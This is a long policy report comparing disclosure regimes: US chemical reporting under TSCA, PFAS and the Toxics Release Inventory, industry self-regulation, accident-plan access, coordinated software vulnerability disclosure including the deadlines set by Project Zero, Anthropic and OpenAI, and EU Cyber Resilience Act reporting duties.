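EPA has been stricter with new chemicals. In roughly the first half of 2026, it found only 13 new substances or uses unlikely to present an unreasonable risk. It found that all the others that completed review might present one, which triggers an order controlling how companies use them. On 1 June, 571 submissions were still pending.

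Industry argues that this system discourages new products. Mondaq's *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing On Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026) reported that John Carey of the ingredients company dsm-firmenich told a House hearing in January 2026 that new-chemical notices fell from 593 in 2015 to 154 in 2025. A trade association witness added that more than 80% of active reviews had passed the 90-day limit. Tracey Woodruff of the University of California, San Francisco, replied that EPA had approved the overwhelming majority of new chemicals since 2016. Both accounts can be true, because a company may abandon a product during a long review that would have ended in approval.

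It is less clear that a shortage of test data causes the delays. Richard Engler, speaking for an industry coalition at a Senate hearing in March, blamed ambiguous wording in the 2016 law. Michal Freedhoff, who ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, warned that the Senate's draft reform could keep EPA from getting data it needs, according to National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026). She also said that about a quarter of EPA's staff had left within a year.

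Congress has been more demanding about PFAS, the large family of long-lasting chemicals that includes PFOA. In 2019 it told EPA to collect information from every company that had manufactured PFAS in any year since 2011. EPA's 2023 rule also covered importers, including those who brought in finished goods containing PFAS. Companies must report how much PFAS they handled, what it was used for, what they know about its health effects and how many workers were exposed. Unlike section 8(e), the rule applies whether or not a company considers its evidence worrying. But it too requires only existing information, not new tests.

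Companies have still not had to report. The submission period was due to begin in November 2024, but EPA moved it to July 2025, then to April 2026. EPA's *Modification to the Start of the Submission Period* (2026) postponed it again, to 31 January 2027 or 60 days after revised requirements take effect, whichever comes first. EPA said the earlier delays were mainly due to its reporting software, and that it needed the latest one to answer thousands of comments on its proposed changes. In August 2026, the Senate rejected a Democratic attempt to bring the deadline forward (Borst, 2026, *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*).

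The proposed changes would exempt imported finished goods, impurities, some by-products, chemicals used only in research, and mixtures and products containing no more than 0.1% PFAS. EPA expects the changes to save companies $786 million to $843 million, according to Mondaq's *TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Requirements Likely To Become Final*. EPA argues that PFAS manufacturers are the companies most likely to have the information it wants. That is probably true of toxicity studies, but an exemption for imports could leave EPA with little idea of how much PFAS enters the country in clothing or cookware.

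By mid-November 2026, EPA had not sent a final version for White House review. If it misses the January date and takes no other action, the original rule will apply without the exemptions. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell expects another postponement, according to National Law Review's *What Is Happening with EPA’s TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule*. The firm also doubts that the reports will be useful, since they cover 2011 to 2022 and many products have changed. Repeated delays have strengthened that objection. Minnesota, meanwhile, set a deadline of 15 September 2026 for manufacturers to report PFAS in products currently on sale, and reports are already being added to its public database.

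## Telling the public: toxic release data, industry codes and trade secrets

Section 8(e) notices go to EPA, and the public sees them only if EPA posts them. Information about factory pollution reaches the public more directly. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later, Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which required US plants to report each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. EPA publishes each plant's figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. The act does not limit releases, so a plant complies by reporting them accurately, however large they are.

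The chemical industry responded to Bhopal with a voluntary code called Responsible Care. Its main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted the code in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with an unfavourable opinion of the industry had risen from 40% to 58% during the 1980s. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful firm could not protect its reputation by itself.

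Responsible Care has ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices in total. Members must have a programme to reduce waste, for example, but they choose their own targets. In the 1990s, members assessed their own progress each year and sent the results to the association. By contrast, the inventory requires plants to publish their results but doesn't set rules for how they operate.

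### How publication is supposed to reduce pollution

The economic argument for voluntary disclosure relies on buyers penalizing companies that don't disclose. That mechanism is weak for pollution, because the people who breathe a plant's emissions are often not its customers. Publishing emissions data therefore has to put pressure on the plant through people other than its customers.

Investors may sell a polluter's shares because they expect fines, lawsuits or stricter regulation. Neighbours may complain, campaign or move away, and local officials may inspect a plant they had ignored. Managers who have never added up their plant's releases may also learn how much material it is wasting.

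Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, tested how investors reacted when EPA first released the data in 1989. He used an event study, which compares a share's movement on a given day with the movement expected from the overall market. If a firm's shares normally match the market, but fall by 0.3% on a day when the market rises by 0.5%, the abnormal return is −0.8%. A company worth $500 million would then be worth $4 million less than expected.

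Hamilton found statistically significant negative abnormal returns for firms that reported releases, with an average loss of $4.1 million on the first day. Print journalists were also more likely to write about firms that reported larger releases. Investors presumably already knew that chemical companies pollute, so the fall in prices suggests that the amounts surprised them. But publicly held companies accounted for only nearly three quarters of the releases, and the other firms had no publicly traded shares for investors to sell.

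Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, followed firms' emissions after the toxic release data came out to see whether a one-day loss in share price changed what managers did. The firms whose share prices fell most on the day of publication later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Konar and Cohen took this as evidence that financial markets can give firms a strong incentive to pollute less.

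The pattern has other possible explanations. Investors may have sold shares in firms that they expected regulators to force into a clean-up, in which case the expected reductions caused the price to fall, rather than the reverse. Firms with unusually high emissions in one year also tend to have lower emissions later. King and Lenox found that poor performers in the chemical industry improved faster than good ones, and suggested that chance might partly explain this, since a plant that has an accidental release one year will look better the next if it avoids another.

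Investors' responses also vary by industry. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* examined three highly polluting industries and found that investors penalised chemical companies for higher emissions but did not reward them for lower ones. For electric utilities it was the reverse. A chemical company that cares only about its share price therefore has a reason to avoid raising its emissions, but less reason to cut them.

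The evidence on neighbours is mixed. Earlier researchers found that the inventory did not influence households' behaviour, but the economist Nicholas Sanders found from house prices that additional inventory data did change people's beliefs about local pollution. Local governments may matter more than neighbours. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui linked petroleum refineries' reported releases to plant-level data. She concluded that others had overstated the inventory's effectiveness, and that its most likely effect was through state and local governments' use of the figures.

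### Did pollution really fall?

The chemical industry's total reported emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly 50% between 1987 and 1996, according to King and Lenox. Many people credit the inventory, but plants write their own reports, and the law does not require them to take measurements for these reports. A plant without measurements may submit a reasonable estimate, so it can report a reduction because it changed its estimation method, without emitting any less.

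De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared companies' reports with readings from EPA's air monitors. When companies reported large reductions, the monitors did not always record similar falls in concentration. De Marchi and Hamilton also examined the first digits of the reported figures. In many natural sets of numbers, 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the least common, so a different pattern can indicate guesswork or invention. The figures for lead and nitric acid did not fit the expected pattern.

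Neither test proves that a particular plant lied. A monitor also picks up pollution from traffic and from businesses too small to report, so its readings may fall less than a neighbouring factory's emissions do. But the results show that the inventory's national totals are a poor measure of how much cleaner the air became.

A plant must report a listed chemical to the inventory only if it has at least ten full-time employees and, in a year, makes or processes 25,000 pounds of the chemical or otherwise uses more than 10,000 pounds. The following example is an invented plant that uses a solvent for cleaning.

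| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Solvent used | 11,000 pounds | 9,500 pounds |
| Solvent released | 6,000 pounds | 5,200 pounds |
| Release in the inventory | 6,000 pounds | No report |

Suppose a plant cuts its releases from 6,000 pounds to 5,200 and no longer files a report. Its releases have fallen by 800 pounds, or 13%, but anyone who adds up the inventory and treats the missing report as zero will count a reduction of 6,000 pounds. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, found that counting missing reports as zero could account for a substantial part of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. A plant can also disappear from the inventory by switching to an unlisted chemical, whether or not the substitute is safer.

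Even the real reductions may have had causes other than publication. During the 1990s, EPA began requiring plants to install specified technology for many of the same chemicals. The inventory started everywhere at once, and there are no comparable earlier figures, so researchers cannot easily compare plants that had to publish with similar ones that did not. The studies of investors make it plausible that publication reduced pollution, but they do not show by how much.

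### What Responsible Care achieved

Researchers can evaluate Responsible Care more convincingly because some firms joined and others did not. The data come from the mandatory inventory, which King and Lenox used to follow 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They remarked that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

They first estimated how much pollution to expect from a facility based on its size and line of business, weighting each pound of a chemical by its toxicity. They then checked whether each firm's facilities emitted more or less than expected. Members tended to be large, well-known companies, which have reputations to protect. But they also emitted more than similar non-members. The code may have attracted firms that wanted its good name to shield them from criticism.

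Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry improved faster after 1990, but members only kept up their earlier pace. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about concluding that the code did harm, but more confident that it had not helped members improve faster than other firms.

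Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with the problem that firms choose whether to join. They studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrates the method with Dow Chemical. If Dow is under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs it less because it has to do some of the work anyway. Its Louisiana plant then becomes a member's plant too, although nothing has changed there. Comparing such plants with similar ones owned by non-members helps separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining.

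On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution at all the plants in the study was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to about four years of that decline. The size of the effect is uncertain. The earlier draft, which used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, found no average effect in most of its calculations and an increase of 7% to 9% in a few. The method would also give misleading results if firms under pressure in one state moved their dirtiest production to another. But neither version found that members' plants became cleaner than others on average.

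An industry code might increase pollution by reducing the risk to companies that pollute. When every member has signed the same principles, outsiders have more trouble telling which ones are careless, an effect King and Lenox called a "smoke screen". Regulators may also inspect members less often. Until the early 2000s, the code did not require anyone outside a company to check its claims, and King and Lenox reported that the association had not expelled anyone for failing to follow the code. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for this leniency, since it often limits how far competitors may punish one another.

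The code seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), a study of 2,963 plants over the same years, found that membership reduced accidents. An explosion can destroy a firm's plant and kill its workers, so the firm has its own reasons to value other members' advice on preventing one. Routine emissions do the firm much less harm. Sharing good practice may therefore be enough where safety already benefits the firm, but not where the firm has to spend money for other people's benefit.

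From 2005 the association, now called the American Chemistry Council, required every participant to obtain independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The pollution findings above cover the years before this change, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger limited their warning to programmes without certification. A certifier can stop a firm from claiming to follow practices it ignores. But if the code sets no target for cutting emissions, a firm can be certified without cutting them.

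King and Lenox pointed to nuclear power as a stronger model. The US nuclear industry also has a safety association, but its members know that a government regulator can step in. The association twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

### Trade secrets

Under the 1986 act, a plant can give EPA the name of a chemical but withhold it from the public as a trade secret, if it justifies the claim to the agency. The inventory then shows only a general category, so a neighbour may learn that the plant released 20,000 pounds of some kind of solvent but cannot look up what that solvent does to people.

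Companies have used secrecy much more widely under TSCA. EPA told the Government Accountability Office, for its 2005 audit, that about 95% of notices for new chemicals contained some information that the company claimed was confidential. Some of these claims protect real investments, because a rival that knows a new chemical's structure may be able to copy it. But claims were easy to make, and EPA seldom had the staff to challenge them.

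TSCA gives health and safety studies much less protection from disclosure than other business information. But for years, companies could black out the chemical's name in the studies they submitted. The public version of a section 8(e) notice might then show that a substance caused tumours in rats without naming it, so workers and customers could not act on the warning. In 2010, EPA announced that it would generally reject these confidentiality claims if the chemical's name was already on its public list.

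The 2016 reform made it harder for companies to keep chemical information secret. They must now justify most secrecy claims when they make them, EPA must review claims that hide a chemical's identity, and most claims lapse after ten years unless renewed. These rules require someone outside the company to judge whether a secret is genuine. Readers of a redacted document cannot judge this themselves, whether the document concerns a chemical or an AI model.

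### Worst-case accident scenarios

Some information could help an attacker as well as a competitor. Under the Clean Air Act, plants that hold large amounts of certain dangerous substances must give EPA a risk management plan. The plan includes worst-case scenarios, which estimate how far away a toxic cloud or explosion could injure people if, for example, a large tank failed. Nearby families have an interest in knowing that distance, but it could also help someone choose a target.

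In 1999, Congress restricted public access to the scenarios. The Justice Department reported the following year that criminals could benefit from having facts about many plants in one place, even if each fact was already public. As a result, access is tiered, so different people may see different parts of the same plan.

| Reader | What the reader can see |
|---|---|
| State and local officials, for official use | The whole plan, including worst-case scenarios |
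| A visitor to a federal reading room | Paper copies of the scenarios for a limited number of plants |
| Anyone with an address to check | Whether the address might lie within a plant's danger zone |

The country has 55 reading rooms, and visitors may not photocopy or remove the documents, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Seeks to Renew Chemical Accident Data Reporting Rules*. Visitors may see the scenarios for up to ten plants per calendar month according to PolicyRisk, or ten per year according to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule. They may also see the scenarios for every plant that could affect the area where they live or work. EPA concedes that even large states have few reading rooms, and that these are generally far from the communities at risk.

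The system may be adequate for a resident who is worried about one plant and can make the trip, but it is nearly useless for comparing plants. At ten a month, one person would need 30 years to read the scenarios for as many facilities as King and Lenox studied, and would have to copy the figures by hand. Journalists could not rank the most dangerous plants in the country, the way they can with the inventory. This gives companies less reason to fear looking worse than their competitors and leaves most of the scrutiny to officials.

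Federal law gives local emergency planning committees the job of preparing for chemical accidents and informing residents, but these committees are not always active. In a 2023 survey that EPA cites, 2,554 committees were active and about 1,236, almost a third of the total, were inactive or of unknown status.

### Accident plans in 2026

Congress restricted only the worst-case information, but the rest of the plans have also been hard to obtain, and EPA has repeatedly changed its rules for releasing them. A 2017 rule required plants to give certain information about their chemical hazards within 45 days to anyone who asked. EPA repealed this requirement in 2019, saying the 2017 rule had given too little weight to terrorism. A 2024 rule restored it for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant, a radius that covers 90% of the worst-case distances for toxic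 releases. EPA cited two studies that found that making information available had not contributed to deliberate attacks.

In 2024, EPA also put most of the unrestricted information on a searchable website called the Public Data Tool. It removed the tool in April 2025, according to EDGI (2026), a group that monitors public access to environmental data.

In February 2026, EPA proposed ending residents' right to request information from plants and instead providing it through the Public Data Tool. For each plant, the tool would list the regulated substances, their safety data sheets, past accidents, emergency contacts and planned exercises. It would have no map, and users could search only by county or by the plant's name. EPA expects the change to save plants $12.8 million a year.

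A public database has advantages over individual requests because residents would not have to identify themselves to the plant and information about every plant would appear in the same form. EPA argues that the Toxics Release Inventory has shown that such data can be easy to obtain without increasing security risks. That argument also weakens the case for removing the map. Without the map, a family near a county border could search its own county and miss a plant two miles away in the next one, while a determined attacker could still find the plant's address in minutes. EPA suggests that people who want to know more ask their local committee, which may be inactive.

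The American Chemistry Council (2026) welcomed the proposal and cited Responsible Care as proof of the industry's commitment to safety. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative research group, argued that too much transparency can endanger national security. EDGI replied that neighbours, workers and emergency crews need the information, and that providing it costs very little compared with the plants' revenues. It also objected that EPA had taken down the data people needed to assess the rule before asking them to comment on it. The environmental law group Earthjustice (2026) analysed an April 2026 copy of the unrestricted database for its own comment, but few residents have a legal organisation's time and expertise.

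The comment period closed on 11 May. The Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda lists the rule as a proposal, and there was no sign of a final version by December 2026.

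## Telling the maker first: coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Knowing the location of a chemical tank can help an attacker choose a target, but he still has to get through the fence, whereas a detailed account of a software flaw may give him most of what he needs. If a researcher publishes such an account, users can switch off the program or restrict access to it, but attackers can use the flaw against everyone who hasn't. If the researcher tells only the maker, the maker can delay the repair because customers won't complain about a flaw they don't know about. Meanwhile, anyone who finds the flaw independently can exploit it.

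### How deadlines became normal

In the early years, researchers generally reported flaws to the maker or to CERT/CC, a coordination centre that opened in 1988. CERT/CC passed reports to the maker and published nothing until a fix was ready, however long that took. Few people openly defended secrecy without a time limit, but Scott Culp, manager of Microsoft's security response centre, came close in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001). He argued that researchers should stop publishing instructions for exploiting flaws, because attackers had used such instructions to build computer worms and administrators did not need them to install a fix.

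Supporters of full disclosure wanted researchers to publish the full details of a flaw immediately. From 1993, researchers could do so on Bugtraq, a public mailing list. Supporters said that makers ignored private reports, and that administrators needed the details to protect their systems until a fix arrived. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued that makers had treated secret flaws as a public relations problem, and that they repaired flaws routinely only because researchers had begun to publish them.

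Today's coordinated vulnerability disclosure is based on a compromise that took shape in 2000. A researcher who called himself Rain Forest Puppy circulated a policy that gave a maker five working days to reply before the finder could publish. That October, CERT/CC announced that it would normally publish a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the maker had fixed it.

Two voluntary international standards describe the maker's side of the process. ISO/IEC 29147, from 2014, covers how a maker receives reports from outsiders and tells users about fixes. ISO/IEC 30111, from 2013, covers how the maker investigates and repairs flaws internally. Neither sets a number of days, so the finder still decides the deadline.

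The best-known deadline comes from Project Zero, a team that Google formed in 2014 to look for unknown flaws in its own and other companies' software. It gave makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* recalls that this led to a public quarrel with Microsoft in 2015, after Google published a Windows flaw before Microsoft had released its fix. Willis (2021), writing for Project Zero, acknowledged critics' concern that quick publication could lead to opportunistic attacks, but argued that defenders gained more than they lost.

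### One flaw, day by day

Suppose a researcher finds that a malicious photograph can take over any phone that opens it. The flaw is in a software library that many phone makers build into their products. The researcher tells the library's maker on day 0.

Under the *90+30 policy* that Google Project Zero followed from 2021, a software maker had 90 days to release a patch. If it did, the team waited another 30 days before publishing the details, to give users time to install the patch. A maker that needed slightly longer could ask for a 14-day grace period. In November 2026, Project Zero dropped both the 30-day wait and the grace period. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the team now publishes a fixed number of days after reporting a flaw to the maker. The period is 90 days at first, 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30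 from 3 January 2028.

| When the maker releases a patch | Details public under 90+30 | Under a fixed 90 days | Under a fixed 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 30 |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 30 |
| Day 100, with a grace period | Day 120 | Day 90 | Day 30 |
| Never | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 30 |

The fixed 90 days is sometimes more lenient than the old policy. A maker that patches on day 47 gets 13 more days before publication, unless it asks Project Zero to publish sooner. But if a maker patches on day 83, its users have only a week to install the update before publication, instead of 30 days. With a fixed 30 days, the details would be published before either maker had patched its product.

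If attackers are already using the flaw, secrecy mostly keeps the victims from finding out, so the 90+30 policy cut the deadline to seven days. The details would be published on day 35 if the maker patched the flaw on day 5, or on day 7 if it released no patch and received no extension.

The schedule is harder to manage when several makers have to act. The library's maker may release its patch on day 47, but each phone maker must then build it into an update, test it and send it out. Willis (2025) called this delay the "upstream patch gap". If one phone maker takes until day 75, attackers have had four weeks to study the patch and work out the flaw it fixes.

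The researcher could instead tell all the phone makers on day 0, under an embargo, so that they can release their updates together. But then everyone has to wait for the slowest company, and any of them might leak the vulnerability. If 20 companies each have a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

In July 2025, Project Zero tried a simpler way to alert phone makers. Within a week of reporting a flaw to a product's maker, it began to publish the maker's name, the product and the deadline, but no technical details. A phone maker that uses the product then knows to ask for the fix. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) expressed mixed feelings about the idea. The drawback is that attackers also learn which product to examine, although this is of little help to them when the product is as large as Windows.

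### Does the threat of publication speed up repairs?

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, studied how quickly makers patched flaws recorded by CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. They estimated that publishing a flaw made a maker that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. For example, a maker with a 1% chance each day of patching a secret flaw would take 100 days on average, and raising that chance to 2.5% would cut the average to 40 days.

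Publication was not random in the study. Researchers may publish early when a flaw is easy to find or already under attack, and a maker would hurry to repair such a flaw anyway. The study also measured the effect of publication, not of a threat to publish. A threat should work in a similar way if makers believe it, since they will want to finish the repair before the harm begins, but that is an inference. The data predate AI tools and automatic updates.

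Project Zero's own figures are more direct evidence about deadlines. When the team began in 2014, some makers took more than six months to fix a flaw, according to Dark Reading's *Google's Project Zero Policy Change Mandates 90-Day Disclosure*. In 2019, makers fixed 97.7% of reported flaws within 90 days. But there is no comparison group of flaws reported without a deadline. Makers were also improving their security for other reasons during those years, and Google's reputation may have made them take its reports more seriously than a stranger's.

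Google Project Zero also publishes the dates of individual reports in *Reporting Transparency*. By 3 November, the 90-day deadline had passed for 46 reports from 2026. Makers had fixed or otherwise closed 37 of them (80%) by the deadline and three more within the 14-day grace period, while six were still open. The 80% rate is well below the 2019 figure, although the sample is small and a few products account for most of the delays.

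Makers closed 15 of the 46 between day 70 and day 90. This suggests they were working to the deadline, since it is unlikely that so many repairs needed almost exactly the time allowed. Regular update schedules might also explain some of the bunching, because a company that releases fixes monthly or quarterly will often close several reports on the same day.

### Why a maker cannot simply wait

When an outsider has found a flaw, the software maker can't pass itself off as a firm that never ran a test. The outsider can prove the flaw exists with a working demonstration, and can make it public without a regulator, a court or a journal editor. The maker can choose only whether a fix will be ready when that happens.

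Coordinated vulnerability disclosure depends on outsiders being able to test the product. Anyone can buy a phone or download a program and look for flaws in it, but outsiders could not have repeated DuPont's study of its pregnant workers.

Independence from the maker matters too. Google owns Project Zero, so how the team treats Google's products is a fair test of whether it applies its rule evenly. Six of the nine reports that missed the 90-day deadline in 2026 concerned Google's Android software or Pixel phones, and the team listed them publicly alongside Samsung's. But Google chooses which competitors' products the team examines, and it can benefit when a rival looks careless.

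Finders don't always use their power to publish. Some fear legal action, and others sell the flaw to a government or a criminal. The system also does much less about flaws that makers discover themselves. A maker can repair such a flaw quietly, or leave it unrepaired, because no outsider has set a deadline for publishing it.

### When AI finds flaws in bulk

Finding serious flaws used to take scarce skill and a lot of time. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source code, each confirmed by a person, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). In April, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave organisations that secure critical software access to its more capable Mythos models. By July, partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI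 models to more security teams*. The figure comes from Anthropic's survey of a limited number of partners, and the company expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

An embargo is most useful when nobody else is likely to find the same flaw. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, reported in April that independent groups using language models were finding the same flaws during embargoes. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a flaw that let anyone check out of an online shop without paying. When the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported it, he learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks.

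Google's *Expanding Transparency* puts the number of duplicate reports to its reward programme at 15 times the 2023 level. The chance that a second person finds any given flaw may have risen by less, because people now send far more reports in total and some of them may be using AI to look for the same easy flaws. But even a modest increase in that chance changes the value of keeping a flaw secret, as a simple calculation shows.

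| Chance each day that someone else finds the flaw | Chance within 30 days | Chance within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 9% |
| 1% | 26% | 60% |

In the first case, another 60 days of secrecy adds about six percentage points of risk, which may be worth accepting for a careful repair. In the second case, it adds 34 percentage points. The second finder may be honest, but the maker can't know that.

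Embargoes among several makers have become especially fragile. In May 2026, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors to give them time to patch a flaw he called Dirty Frag. Within hours, others who had found the same type of flaw published it. None of the distributors had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

AI also makes it easier to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes. Anand used a language model to turn a patch for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working attack in 30 minutes, which used to take experienced specialists days. Open-source projects face a further problem because they usually write their fixes in public. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can build attacks from clues in this public work, so projects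 must release their fixes faster.

These examples may exaggerate the danger to an ordinary user. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports Google's finding that, by August, attacks had been observed on only 0.23% of the flaws published in 2026. But the number of flaws under attack rose to 141 in those eight months, from 127 in all of 2025. Google's researchers suggest that most of the growth came from flaws that were already public, perhaps because AI helps attackers study patches and announcements. Repairing flaws faster and installing patches faster would both help against those attacks, but publishing flaws sooner would help only if it made makers work faster.

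### Shorter deadlines and tired maintainers

Project Zero and Anthropic both concluded that keeping flaws secret is now less useful. Project Zero announced its new schedule on 13 November 2026. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. The new deadlines apply to reports made on or after 1 January 2027.

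When Project Zero consulted makers, they objected that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws while they were still speeding up their work. They also said that a strict deadline could push them to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more dangerous ones, and that makers who could not meet it might stop trying. The gradual schedule deals with the first objection but not really with the second. If only one of a company's two unfixed flaws has a publication date, the company has an obvious reason to fix that one first.

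Project Zero does not vary the deadline by severity. It argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do, not how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic gives makers less time for severe flaws. Neither approach is clearly right, because a more severe flaw does more harm both if someone finds it during the embargo and if the researcher publishes it before the maker has a fix.

Whether 30 days is realistic depends on the maker. Of Project Zero's 46 reports, makers closed 15 within 30 days. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that Natalie Silvanovich, a member of the team, told critics that volunteer-run projects had fixed every flaw it reported to them in 2026 in less than 30 days, except one that took 31. The team's table is consistent with this: FreeType, which draws text on screens, closed its four reports within four days, and the slowest of five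 Linux kernel repairs took 31 days. The other reports that makers closed late went to large companies, which often have to test a fix on many devices.

But Project Zero sent these projects only a handful of reports each. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that shorter deadlines would eventually make maintainers, the people who look after a program's code, "burn out and give up". Maintainers already handle far more reports than Project Zero sends. Anthropic's public dashboard shows how many reports one company sends.

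| Stage of Anthropic's open-source work | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models identified | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, after review or directly | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported. In May the figure was 6% (97 of 1,596), based on counts in The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. Many reports are recent, so maintainers will still patch some of the rest. But several had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without having an outside firm check them, sometimes at the maintainers' request.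 Maintainers then have to weed out any false alarms themselves.

The outside firms have also become a bottleneck. Anthropic has not yet reported many of the flaws they have confirmed, because it lacks the capacity to do so. A deadline does not limit this delay, because it starts only when the maintainer receives the report.

### The policies of Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers are now among those who find the most flaws in other people's software, so their disclosure policies matter more than most researchers' policies. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) differs sharply from Anthropic's.

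| | Anthropic, from January 2027 | OpenAI, September 2025 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | None |
| More time | 14 days on request if the maker is making progress | Open-ended by default |
| Flaw already under attack | Seven days, with a possible seven more | May publish without consent |
| Maker does not reply | Tries to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days, then publishes at the deadline | May publish or tell a coordinator |

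OpenAI usually publishes only with the maker's consent, but reserves the right to publish without it if the maker is unresponsive or careless, or if publication is in the public interest. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI said it chose this policy because it expected AI to find more flaws, and more complex ones, which might take makers longer to repair properly. Anthropic and Project Zero also expected AI to find more flaws, but gave more weight to the risk that someone else would find the same ones.

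OpenAI's approach puts less pressure on a volunteer who is doing his best, but a slow maker doesn't know when, or whether, OpenAI will stop waiting. If the evidence on deadlines is right, that uncertainty will slow some repairs. OpenAI wrote the policy before most of the 2026 evidence on rediscovery appeared, and its case for open-ended timelines now looks weaker.

Anthropic has a firmer rule but has not always enforced it. A few weeks after the dashboard's launch, the security company VulnCheck found ten flaws on it that had passed the 90-day deadline without publication, and 168 more that would reach it within 30 days. When Anthropic announced the shorter deadlines in November, it gave maintainers another 30 days on serious flaws that were already overdue, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. This leniency may have been sensible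 for overloaded volunteers, since publishing hundreds of unfixed flaws at once could do a lot of damage. But makers who expect extensions have less reason to hurry, so a finder that reports thousands of flaws may struggle to keep its threat to publish believable.

VulnCheck also found the earlier policy contradictory. In the current version, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic promises to share details with defenders when a patch appears or the deadline passes, whichever is sooner, but also to wait about 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. Defenders presumably get a partial account first, but a maintainer could reasonably ask how much it will contain.

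Anthropic lets outsiders see roughly how many flaws it is keeping secret. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the flaw's details. Nobody can work out the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. The list had 7,349 entries in early November. Like a clinical trial registry, it makes missing results visible, although Anthropic decides which flaws to enter.

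## Telling the government: legal duties to report software flaws and attacks

Project Zero and Anthropic set their own deadlines for publishing flaws. Since 11 September 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), usually called the Cyber Resilience Act, has also required companies that sell software or connected devices in the European Union to tell public authorities about certain flaws and attacks by set deadlines. The Act's main security requirements, including a duty to fix flaws without delay, apply only from 11 December 2027.

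### Two triggers

A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must report it. According to Mondaq, a flaw counts as exploited when there is reliable evidence that someone has used it maliciously, without the system owner's permission. A flaw that a researcher demonstrates in good-faith testing does not count, and neither does a dangerous flaw that nobody has exploited.

The other trigger is a severe incident, which is one that harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or that could put malicious code into the product or a customer's network. The Act's preamble gives the example of an attacker who inserts malicious code into the channel a maker uses to send security updates. The maker must report this even if no customer has installed the bad update, because the possibility of harm is enough.

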